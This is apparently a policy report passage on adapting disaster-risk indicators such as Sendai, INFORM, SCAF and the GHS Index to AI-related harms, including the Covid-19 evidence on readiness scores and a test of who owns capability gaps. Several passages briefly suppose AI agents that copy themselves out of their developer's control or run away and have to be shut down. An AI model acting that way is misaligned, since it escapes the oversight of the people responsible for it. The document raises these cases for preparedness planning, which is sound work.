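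On preparation, 141 countries had national strategies by 2025, up from 56 in 2015. Only 116 reported having local strategies, and in those countries an average of 72% of local governments had adopted one. That average leaves out around 80 countries, which probably do worse.

More than 60% of countries report having an early warning system that covers several hazards, according to UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025*. UN DESA's *From Risk to Resilience* puts the share below half among the least developed countries and at a third among small island states. UNDRR also found that disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive systems. Warnings surely save lives, but they don't account for the whole difference, because countries that can afford good warning systems can usually also afford sturdier buildings and better hospitals.

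Missing data remains a problem. In its midterm review of the framework, the United Nations called global access to disaster data inadequate, and in July 2026 Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, still described progress as uneven (UNDRR, 2026). The existing data are "country-owned" and "government validated" (UNDRR, *Sendai Framework Monitor*, 2026). This probably makes governments more willing to take part, but it also means they grade themselves, as American states do.

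### An AI version of the seven targets

A government could adapt all seven targets to AI-related harm. One possible version is below.

| Target | What to count | Who would count it | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people in incidents where AI played a documented part | Health ministry | Coroners' findings, accident investigations |
| B. People affected | Patients whose treatment an attack delayed; victims of AI-assisted fraud | Health service and police | Hospital records, crime reports, victim surveys |
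| C. Economic loss | Direct losses as a share of GDP | National statistics office | Insurance claims, bank fraud reports |
| D. Infrastructure and services | Days of lost hospital, power, water or payment services | The regulator for each sector | Compulsory outage reports |
| E. Strategies | Major AI-related hazards for which a plan names a responsible institution and a budget | National auditor | Published plans and budgets |
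| F. International cooperation | Money and technical help for defences in poorer countries | Aid ministry | Aid accounts |
| G. Early warning | Organisations that receive a warning and act on it in time | Cybersecurity and health agencies | Alert logs, timed drills |

Two of these rows deliberately differ from the Sendai indicators. For target D, Sendai counts disruptions, so a hospital that loses its records for ten minutes counts the same as one that loses them for ten days. Counting days of disruption would fix this. For target E, the auditor would give no credit for a strategy that doesn't assign the work to anyone specific.

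Measures for forged messages and propaganda would need more than a new row, because the damage depends on what people come to believe.

### A worked example: warning the hospitals

Suppose the state in the ransomware example has 200 hospitals and wants to know how well it could warn them about an attack spreading through software they share. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the warning system | Finding | Score |
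|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack (like G-2) | The state grades itself "substantial" | 0.75 |
| Reaching hospitals (like G-3) | 180 of 200 hospitals receive alerts | 0.90 |
| Planning what to do (like G-4) | 60 of 200 hospitals have a plan for acting on an alert | 0.30 |
| Explaining the risk (like G-5) | The state grades itself "limited" | 0.25 |
| **Compound score (like G-1)** | 2.20 ÷ 4 | **0.55** |

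A score of 0.55 would lift the state just out of the "limited to moderate" group. However, at most 60 hospitals both receive alerts and have a plan for them, and the number could be as low as 40 if all 20 of the hospitals that alerts don't reach have plans. A warning is useful only if every step works, but an average lets a strong step make up for a weak one. The state could raise its score to about 0.61 by publishing better risk information and upgrading that grade to "moderate", even if no more hospitals could act on a warning. (Indices that score whole countries have the same problem on a larger scale.)

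The state would do better to add a counterpart to G-6. It could send a test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and count the hospitals that disconnect their backups from the network within two hours. If 35 did, the result would be 17.5%, which is much lower than 0.55 and much closer to what the state needs to know. The state can also set a capability target for this indicator.

### Why AI-related losses are hard to count

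The most obvious problem is attribution. Investigators can't tell from a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose they investigate 1,000 ransomware attacks, confirm that AI was used in 100, rule it out in 300, and can't tell in the other 600. AI's share could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Even a confirmed case doesn't prove that AI caused the loss, since the criminals might have succeeded without it. And once most criminals use AI for routine work, nearly every attack will involve it, so the count will rise and fall with the overall level of cybercrime.

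A sensible solution is to count all ransomware losses and record AI's role separately as confirmed, ruled out or unknown. Hospitals need the total anyway to plan their response. The separate record would be more useful for deciding whether to restrict AI models.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Sendai compares deaths with an average over about ten years, but a ten-year baseline for AI would mostly cover years before capable models existed, and a single year depends too much on luck. Suppose ransomware cost a country's hospitals 400 days of service in 2023, 900 in 2024, 600 in 2025 and 700 in 2026. Losses in 2026 were 75% higher than in 2023 but 22% lower than in 2024, and a minister could truthfully announce either figure. The government should set the baseline before the results come in. Drills have less of this problem because the state can repeat the same test under the same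 conditions.

Under-reporting can be just as misleading. Companies often have reasons not to report an attack, such as fear of lawsuits or losing customers. If there are 1,000 attacks one year and victims report 10% of them, the official count is 100. If attacks fall to 800 the next year but a new law raises reporting to 25%, the count doubles to 200. Anonymous surveys of businesses could help estimate the share that goes unreported.

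Counting losses by country can also mislead when harms cross borders. An attacker in one country might use a model from a second, running on servers in a third, to shut down hospitals in five others. Counting each loss where the victims live avoids double counting and gives the right world total. But the countries best placed to prevent the attack might record no losses and so look safe by this measure.

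### What incident records can supply now

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), provides a shared vocabulary. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't done so.

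Most of these harms fit within targets A to D, except violations of rights, which the OECD defines to include breaches of intellectual property law. Simply counting incidents would give a copyright dispute the same weight as a death. The words "directly or indirectly" also don't resolve the attribution problem. The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address, which probably made the definitions easier to accept but will make national totals harder to compare.

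Two public collections, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database, already gather cases. Two researchers who had worked on the database helped draft the OECD's definitions, according to their employer, the Digital Safety Research Institute. Both collections rely heavily on news reports, so their totals depend on what journalists notice and what companies admit. A rising total could mean more harm, more AI use or just more press interest. I wouldn't use either collection to calculate a loss rate.

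Incident records are much better as a source of scenarios. Planners can find real cases of chatbots and automated systems failing, and check whether a proposed set of indicators would have detected them. Records of AI hazards may be even more valuable than records of incidents, because near misses are the only direct evidence about disasters that haven't happened. Planners should want to hear about an agent that tried to copy itself to another server and failed because it lacked a password, even though the attempt would add nothing to targets A to D.

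### AI in the UN's own work

UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a study for the framework's midterm review, concluded that both existential risk and technological hazards fall within Sendai's scope. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or cause society to collapse irreversibly worldwide. The study named AI and biotechnology as major drivers of accelerating change, and argued that the risks of new technologies are no longer small compared with their benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the weight this gives to speculative dangers. The conclusion about scope is less controversial, and it implies that governments could track AI-related disasters without first negotiating a new mandate.

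Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts about which of the 302 hazards on the UN's list could grow into global catastrophes, and used 254 responses. They calculated the share of respondents who thought each hazard could escalate this way. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could, while opinion on flash floods was split 38 to 39. The ten hazards with the most agreement included pandemics, nuclear weapons and infrastructure disruption.

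AI couldn't be among the ten because it wasn't on the list. Respondents raised it as a missing driver of risk, along with climate change, and Stauffer and colleagues concluded that these two had the most potential to create or amplify other hazards. That conclusion fits the literature they reviewed, but AI has no agreement score to compare with the others. The scores are also fragile, since a hazard needed only five responses to qualify, which may help explain why harmful algal blooms were among the ten. The UN's revised list of 2025, which UNDRR describes as covering 281 hazards, keeps the same eight broad types, so AI still has no type of its own.

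The expertise behind this work also comes from a narrow range of countries. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a background review for the UN project, found that authors in the US and UK accounted for about 65% of the academic literature in its search, and authors in Africa for about 1%. Indicators based only on that literature could easily miss the concerns of people in other countries.

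Stauffer and colleagues find that the worst hazards tend to grow exponentially and overwhelm the usual response, whereas governments have built their systems around events of known frequency and manageable severity. Loss indicators have the same weakness, because they would stay near zero for an AI-assisted pandemic until it began, when it would be too late to learn from them. For hazards like this, governments have to rely almost entirely on preparation indicators. Stauffer and colleagues also recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that could slow or stop a disaster's growth. A government could turn one into an indicator by running a drill and timing how long a cloud company takes to shut down every copy of a runaway agent.

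Governments could include AI in the next framework, since IRDR (2026), an international programme of disaster research, expects negotiations on that framework to begin in 2027. They could also start sooner on their own. PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Monitor* describes a place for nationally defined targets and indicators alongside the global ones, and countries already use custom indicators to test their early warning systems. A country could add its hospital drill as a custom indicator and have several years of results before a new framework takes effect.

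## Scoring a whole country's readiness

Ministers and aid donors often want a single number, ministers to judge whether their country is ready and donors to see which country most needs help. Neither is likely to read through dozens of separate indicators. A composite index combines the indicators into one score, but the people who build it make several choices, and each can change which country ranks higher.

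### Building an index step by step

The INFORM Risk Index rates each country's risk of a humanitarian crisis. The European Commission runs it jointly with UN and humanitarian partners.

The *INFORM Risk Methodology*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides risk into three dimensions. Hazard and exposure is the chance that people will be caught in an event such as a flood or a war. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses of households and individuals, such as poverty, and lack of coping capacity covers those of institutions and infrastructure.

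The builders then chose indicators to stand in for each dimension. The 2024 edition uses 74 indicators for 191 countries (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024, *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*). The data have to be reliable, public and available worldwide, which rules out many useful measures. For example, an index can't include the share of hospitals able to restore their files within 72 hours if only one country has tested this.

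Poverty rates and numbers of doctors come in different units, so index builders convert every indicator to a common scale. INFORM's scale runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. Someone has to decide which values score 0 and 10. Suppose a country has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people. If no beds scores 10 and five beds scores 0, the country gets a 5. If it takes ten beds to score 0, the same country gets a 7.5.

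Weights matter just as much. Suppose country A scores 8 for cyber readiness and 3 for biological readiness, while country B scores 4 and 6. With equal weights, A ranks higher, by 5.5 to 5.0. If biology counts for 70% of the total, B ranks higher, by 5.4 to 4.5. Data alone can't determine the right weights, because they partly reflect how much people care about each harm.

The last step is aggregation. INFORM gives its three dimensions equal weight and takes the cube root of their product:

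Risk = ∛(hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)

This is a geometric mean, and it can give quite different results from the ordinary average:

| Scores on the three dimensions | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Geometric mean with reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The two countries have the same ordinary average, but the geometric mean puts the first at lower risk because low scores pull it down. INFORM uses the geometric mean at the top level because a hazard does harm only if it reaches people who can't withstand it. If any of the three dimensions scores zero, the overall risk is also zero.

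That logic would be wrong for combining separate hazards. A country with terrible floods isn't safe just because it has few earthquakes or storms. So lower down in the index, the builders subtract each score from ten before taking the geometric mean, which turns 8, 2, 2 into 2, 8, 8. The geometric mean of those is about 5.0, and subtracting that from ten gives a final score of about 5.0. The first country now looks riskier than the second.

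On a readiness index, where higher is better, the plain geometric mean penalises weak links. For the invented hospital-warning system, it would lower the score from 0.55 to 0.47. That is an improvement, but 0.47 is still far above the 17.5% of hospitals that acted on the test alert in time, and no way of averaging scores can make up for not measuring performance.

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that INFORM's scores change little when the weights, the aggregation formula or the method of filling in missing data is changed. This may be because poor countries tend to do badly on several dimensions at once, so most formulas rank them in a similar order. An AI index might be less stable. A rich country can be highly exposed to cyberattacks because so much of it is online, but also very well equipped to respond, so its score would depend on how much weight the formula gives to each.

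The audit also has a limited purpose. Written by staff of the same Joint Research Centre, it describes statistical soundness as necessary but not sufficient. An index can be consistent and stable without predicting what happens in a crisis.

### An index for AI-related harm

INFORM's human-made hazards are mainly about conflict, so it doesn't directly measure readiness for AI. The closest equivalent is the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, or SCAF (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025). Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, but the harm also depends on where people use it. For example, a model that writes good malware is more dangerous in a country where hospitals rarely update their software. SCAF is meant to supply the information about the country that these tests leave out.

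SCAF sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Gandhi and colleagues worked out examples for two kinds of attack:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds; population health; crowding and travel; extremist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
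| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of security professionals; take-up of software patches | Emergency plans; trained responders; disease surveillance; stockpiles of medicines and vaccines |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure; AI tools that find and fix flaws | Screening of DNA orders; sharing of information on threats; equipment standards; AI-assisted detection |

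They add some general indicators of vulnerability, including national income, the strength of the state, and democracy and peace.

Unlike INFORM, SCAF has no hazard dimension. This is sensible for now, since nobody has a long enough record to estimate how often AI-assisted attacks will occur. But it means a SCAF score doesn't measure risk, so a country could improve on every indicator and still be in more danger if attackers improved faster.

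The categories also overlap. Hospital beds count as vulnerability in the table, although a society uses them to cope. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this. They considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, but decided it would be hard to measure.

Gandhi and colleagues also considered a category for loss of control over AI systems, but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to deal with it were still underdeveloped. Choosing indicators for a biological attack is fairly easy because planners know roughly what responders would have to do, such as detecting the disease and treating patients. There was no comparable list of tasks for a runaway AI system. They expect to add the category as research matures on human oversight, developers' internal use of their own models, and emergency response.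 Until then, a country could score very well on SCAF with no way to shut down such a system.

Governments could use the results to decide where to invest. Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that developers could adjust their safeguards to each country, for example by giving cyber risks lower priority where resilience to them is high. This second use is much more doubtful, because someone in a well-defended country could use a lightly restricted model to attack hospitals in a badly defended one.

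### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried SCAF on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. They didn't calculate a total score. The most interesting results are pairs of figures on the same subject that support opposite conclusions. Several of these figures come from the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scores countries' ability to deal with outbreaks.

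| Subject | Reassuring figure | Worrying figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of the UN telecommunications agency's Global Cybersecurity Index | Only 15% of government entities met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |
| Oversight of research that could be misused | Second in the world on the GHS Index | A score of only 50%, and no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale |
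| Health system capacity | Fifth in the world on the GHS Index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Trained staff | Full marks on the GHS Index for its epidemiology workforce | Only two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the past year |

The reassuring figures mostly compare Australia with other countries. If almost every country does badly at something, even the one ranked second in the world may be poorly prepared. A country can also get full marks for its epidemiology workforce with just one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people.

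The 15% figure is the most useful one in the trial because it comes with a target. The Australian government had already decided what its entities must do, so we know that 85% of them fell short. Gandhi and colleagues had no benchmark for most of the other indicators. They acknowledge that they couldn't judge whether Australia's performance was adequate, because they had neither defined an ideal state of resilience nor collected comparable data from other countries. For example, whether 2.5 beds per 1,000 people is enough depends on how many people an attack would injure and how quickly they would need treatment. THIRA scenarios answer this kind of question. SCAF would be far more informative if each indicator had a capability target.

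Even so, they identified four areas in which Australia might improve:

- stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies;
- screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and training for such attacks;
- cybersecurity practices across government;
- the cybersecurity workforce.

The evidence for these is uneven. Gandhi and colleagues explain the workforce problem partly by the share of entities meeting core requirements, which seems to be the 15% figure again. Their only count of workers is the 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and most software developers aren't security specialists.

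Some information also appears twice, such as Australia's perfect GHS score for communicating risks to the public, which is listed under both coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek warn that an index built from other composite indices may count the same facts more than once, and that its builders can't control how those other indices work. Such an index also inherits any flaws in the indices it uses, so SCAF's biological half depends heavily on whether GHS scores measure what they seem to measure.

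Gandhi and colleagues mention that in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. But their cyber indicators also fail to measure how many organisations rely on the same supplier. They measure how much people use digital services, so two countries with equal internet use would look the same even if one had a single supplier for all its hospitals and the other had twenty.

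*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) later adapted SCAF to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. In this version, a company adds to society's vulnerability when its agents spread through critical infrastructure. It adds to coping capacity when it gives customers monitoring tools and help with incidents, and to adaptive capacity when it limits dangerous uses or publishes what it learns from failures. Assessing companies fills a gap, since a government can't easily change how a supplier designs its agents. However, public documents are better evidence of a company's policies than of whether its customers could recover from a failure.

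### Did high scores mean fewer Covid-19 deaths?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first GHS Index in late 2019, just before Covid-19 spread around the world. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 34 indicators in six categories. The average score was about 40, and the United States came first with 83.5.

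The other main measure was the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). The World Health Organization (WHO) launched this voluntary assessment after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, to help countries find gaps in their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

Early comparisons suggested that countries with higher scores suffered more in the coronavirus pandemic, though they should have suffered less if the scores measured readiness. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 OECD countries on their record up to 15 May 2020. Their measure gave equal weight to cases and deaths per million people, tests per thousand, and the share of patients who had recovered. The United States came 32nd. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands, second and third on the GHS Index, came 35th and 36th.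 New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the index, came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries with better GHS ranks tended to perform worse.

This is weak evidence. Mid-May 2020 was very early in the pandemic, and the virus had reached some countries weeks before others. Some of the recovery rates are also badly wrong. New Zealand's is 124%, which is impossible, and those for the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Norway are all below 1%. These low rates helped push the UK and the Netherlands to the bottom.

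Other early work didn't support the scores either. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both measures with deaths per million in the first half of 2020. The correlations were 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, so higher scores went with slightly more deaths. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but this doesn't confirm that both are sound, because two groups of experts can agree when they share the same assumptions.

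*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in The Lancet, is a much more thorough analysis, covering 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. Before testing the scores, they adjusted for conditions that governments mostly can't control, such as age, climate, altitude and national income. Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE had a meaningful association with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic did well on both outcomes despite low scores.

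Trust was a better predictor. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. A plausible explanation is that people follow public health advice when they believe it and expect their neighbours to follow it too. Among richer countries with plenty of vaccine, those with higher trust also had higher vaccination rates.

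Trust between people was closely linked to low corruption and low income inequality, so the 40% figure may partly reflect those. Trust had no clear association with the share of infected people who died. The 40% figure is also uncertain because many of the infection numbers are model estimates. For Afghanistan, the model estimated 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111. The top of that range is possible only if some people caught the virus more than once.

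### The 2023 reanalysis

A year later, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared GHS scores with deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021, after correcting for two problems that made well-prepared countries look bad.

Countries with good laboratories and death records count more of their Covid-19 deaths, so they appear to have suffered more than countries that under-report. Ledesma and colleagues therefore used excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. Age also distorts comparisons between countries, because Covid-19 killed far more old people than young ones and richer countries tend to have older populations.

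Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. The first has an old population, is well prepared, and has 8,000 excess deaths. The second has a young population, is badly prepared, and has 5,000 excess deaths but reports only 500. If the first country reports all its deaths, the official rates are 80 per 100,000 people in the first country and 5 in the second, so preparedness appears to do great harm. Counting the unreported deaths raises the second country's rate to 50, which is still lower than the first's.

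Suppose the first country would have had 10,000 deaths and the second 2,000 if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country. Dividing actual deaths by these expected deaths gives 0.8 for the first country and 2.5 for the second, so the well-prepared country now looks about three times better.

Ledesma and colleagues calculated this ratio for every country, using the United States as the reference. Before they adjusted for age, the correlation between GHS scores and excess death rates was 0.11, close to zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so higher scores were associated with fewer deaths. The relationship held when they also adjusted for national income, and each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

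*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that, in the first 300 days after a country's first reported case, each 10% increase in the GHS Index was associated with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths. After correction for missing deaths, each 10% increase was instead associated with a 7% lower death rate, and after further correction for age, with a 10% lower rate. Only the last result is distinguishable from no effect, and barely so.

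Ledesma and colleagues overstate their results when they present them as confirmation that preparedness saves lives. Their main estimates of excess deaths came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that also supplied the data for the Lancet analysis. When they used estimates from the WHO or The Economist instead, the relationship between the index and deaths disappeared. Three of the eight authors also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. This doesn't make them wrong, and they reported the unfavourable results openly, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation.

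### Why the studies disagree

The early finding that well-prepared countries did worse was probably mostly misleading. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) attribute much of it to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. Changing only the date at which deaths were counted could also reverse the result. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared major EU countries and the UK and found that the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

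It's harder to say whether high scores helped. In countries scoring below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates of excess deaths were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. The index appears to predict excess deaths well if IHME is right, but not at all if the WHO is. Reliable death records from these low-scoring countries would settle the question, but many don't have them, so each group of modellers had to fill the gap with its own assumptions.

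The Lancet analysis and the 2023 reanalysis also used similar data to measure different outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues looked at infections separately from deaths among the infected, and adjusted for many conditions, including body weight and smoking. Ledesma and colleagues looked at total deaths, which reflect both outcomes, and adjusted only for age and income. Adjusting for more conditions removes more false explanations, but it can also remove part of a real effect if good preparation works partly by changing those conditions.

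Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the modelling problem by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher GHS scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But richer economies both scored higher on average (57.9, against 47.4 for emerging economies) and had fewer excess deaths. Within each group, the relationship was weaker and, in most years, no longer statistically significant. The index may therefore have reflected the general advantages of being a rich, well-run country. The groups were fairly small, though, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

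The details of the 2023 reanalysis support the same conclusion. Of the index's six categories, "risk environment", which covers things like political stability, inequality and infrastructure, was the most closely related to deaths. It was also the only category still related to deaths in the WHO and Economist data. One item within it, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, much stronger than the −0.39 for the whole index. Neither the health systems category nor the item for practising response plans had a clear relationship with deaths after adjusting for income.

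This helps to explain the result for the United States, which had the highest GHS score in the world but only the 41st lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame different policies in different states, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials. The country had plenty of resources but used them badly. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, all islands that could control who came in, had some of the lowest ratios. A country can also get a high score by preparing carefully for a different disease from the one it ends up facing.

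### Lessons for AI readiness scores

Supporters of the health indices can reasonably argue that nobody designed these tools to predict how a country would fare in a particular pandemic, as both Bollyky and colleagues and Ledesma and colleagues point out. The indices are inventories of plans and resources, and it is useful to know that a country lacks a laboratory whether or not index scores correlate with pandemic outcomes.

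Anyone who uses a score to decide what to fund is predicting that raising the score will reduce harm. The Covid-19 evidence gives only modest support for that, so a government would be unwise to fund whichever project adds most to its total on an AI readiness index. The individual indicators are more useful because an official can see what to fix from Australia's 15%, but not from an overall score of 68.

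AI-related harm has the same reporting problem as Covid-19. In the Australian trial, 30.5% of businesses with at least ten employees had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. In SCAF, the higher rate counts as a sign of vulnerability, but it could reflect better detection or reporting. Index builders could reduce this problem by running the same simulated attack on a sample of businesses in each country and recording how many notice it.

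Wealth would be a problem too, because rich countries will probably score highest on almost any AI readiness index and may also recover faster from attacks for reasons that have little to do with the defences on the list. The index's builders should check whether it predicts anything that national income or government effectiveness doesn't already predict. A simple first step is to compare countries with similar incomes, as Jang and colleagues did.

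The results on trust suggest a possible addition to SCAF, whose prototype includes the strength of the state but has no indicator for whether people trust the government or one another. Trust could matter a great deal in an AI-assisted epidemic, where the response would again depend on people following advice, and perhaps less in a ransomware attack, where specialists do most of the work. It would be better to include trust only in the scores for hazards where it plausibly matters.

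Researchers could test whether a cyber readiness score predicts anything without waiting for an AI catastrophe. The CrowdStrike failure hit many countries on the same day, so they could compare how long each country's hospitals took to recover, after allowing for how many of their computers had crashed, much as Ledesma and colleagues allowed for age. If 10,000 hospital computers crashed in a country and the reference country needed an average of two days to restore each one, the expected loss would be 20,000 computer-days. An actual loss of 30,000 would give a ratio of 1.5. The failure involved no attacker, so the comparison would test only the ability to restore services. But if countries with high scores for coping capacity recovered no faster than the rest, that would be a good reason to change the index before relying on it.

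## Finding the gaps that nobody owns

A country can discover that its water systems would take weeks to recover from an attack and still have nobody responsible for making recovery faster. People often assume that somebody has the job. Emerson Brooking, who used to work on cyber policy at the US Department of Defense, says many people wrongly believed that the department was responsible for defending every network in the country. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, says the military explicitly doesn't have that mission. Civilian cyber defence fell to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up in 2018.

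### A test of ownership

Owning a capability gap has four parts. The owner needs a duty to close the gap, which can come from a law, an order or a contract. It needs the authority to do whatever that takes, such as inspecting a company or ordering a shutdown, and a budget for the work. There also has to be a test of whether the work has succeeded, preferably run by somebody else. A gap is unowned if no single institution has the duty, the authority and the budget. If only the test is missing, the gap still has an owner, but that owner can neglect the work for years without anyone noticing.

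For each gap, a planner writes down who holds each part and what the evidence is: the clause in the law, the line in the budget, the date of the last drill. It helps to ask the institutions separately, because two of them may each name the other. An unowned gap then falls into one of four groups:

- It is unassigned if nobody has the duty to close it.
- It is assigned without means if an institution has the duty but lacks the authority or the money, and no other body can supply them.
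- It is split if all the parts exist but different bodies hold them.
- It is left to a firm if only a company can do the work, the company has no duty to do it, and most of the loss would fall on other people.

Suppose a state has 300 small water utilities that control their pumps with the same software, and attackers use AI agents to break into it. Some small utilities really are poorly defended. James Lewis, a cyber policy researcher, told McKay about local utilities with around 12 employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time. In this example, the state has set a target for each of the four tasks below and falls short on all of them.

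| Task | Duty | Authority | Money | Test | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pumps by hand for a week | Each utility | Each utility | Nobody | None | Assigned without means |
| Decide which towns get the few specialists first | Nobody | Governor | State emergency fund | None | Unassigned |
| Make sure utilities act on a warning within a day | State cyber office | Water regulator | State cyber office | Yearly drill | Split |
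| Repair the flaw in the software | Nobody | Software company | Software company | None | Left to a firm |

To close the first gap, the utilities need money to train staff and install manual controls. The governor could close the second in an afternoon by naming an official to make the decision. A bigger budget for the cyber office would do little to close the third, because the office can already send warnings but can't make a utility act on them. The regulator would have to use its own powers or take over the task. For the fourth, the state could write repair deadlines into its contracts or make the software company liable for losses. If the planner had recorded only that the state was unready for all four tasks, officials would probably have asked for more money, which by itself would close only the first gap.

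### Why nobody volunteers

Some of these gaps are oversights, but many persist because closing them isn't worthwhile for those who would have to do it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that defences against AI failures are a public good. The benefits spread across many people, while the few who provide them must slow their own development, limit what they release or pay for capacity that usually sits idle.

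Suppose a shared team of recovery specialists would cost $10 million a year and save each of 20 hospital groups $1 million in expected losses. The team is worth twice what it costs, but no single group will pay $10 million to save $1 million. If all 20 split the bill, each pays $500,000 to save $1 million. But a group that drops out keeps its $500,000 and still benefits if the others fund the team and it serves everyone. Economists call this free riding, and if enough groups do it, the team won't be funded.

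Cooperation is harder still when nobody knows how much defence is enough. Mengesha cites experiments, framed around climate change, in which players could avert a catastrophe if their contributions reached a threshold. When the players didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed.

For example, suppose ten companies can each pay up to $20 million into a common defence, and a disaster will cost each of them $50 million unless the total reaches a threshold. If they all know the threshold is $100 million, and nine have paid $10 million each, the tenth has a strong reason to pay $10 million too, because it would avoid a $50 million loss.

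Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from zero to $200 million, with every amount equally likely. The tenth payment cuts the chance of disaster by 10/200, or five percentage points. That reduction is worth $25 million to the ten companies together but only $2.5 million to the one that pays, so it keeps its money. The same reasoning applies to the other nine, so nobody pays and the disaster is virtually certain, although they could have ruled it out for $20 million each.

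Doubt about what others will do, which Mengesha blames for the collapse, can't be the whole explanation. In this example, a company that knew exactly what the others would pay would still do better by paying nothing. Sharing plans therefore helps most when companies are willing to pay their part and only need to know that the others will too. When companies would free ride even knowing this, somebody has to change the payoffs, as governments can through taxes, legal duties and penalties.

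Companies also have reasons to be vague about what they would do in a crisis. A published rule about when to stop a deployment leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. A rule that triggers too easily damages their credibility.

Some AI-related harms also cross institutional boundaries. Mengesha's examples include a cyberattack that undermines safety procedures in biology laboratories, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. The leading developers' safety policies have no explicit triggers or response plans for such cases. The officials in charge of laboratory safety and cybersecurity could each reasonably think the other was responsible for dealing with the cyberattack.

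### A registry of who would do what

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent technical panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had committed. Because the plans would share a standard format, the authority could compare them and look for gaps and overlaps. Lessons from drills and real incidents would feed back into the scenarios. The plans could stay confidential.

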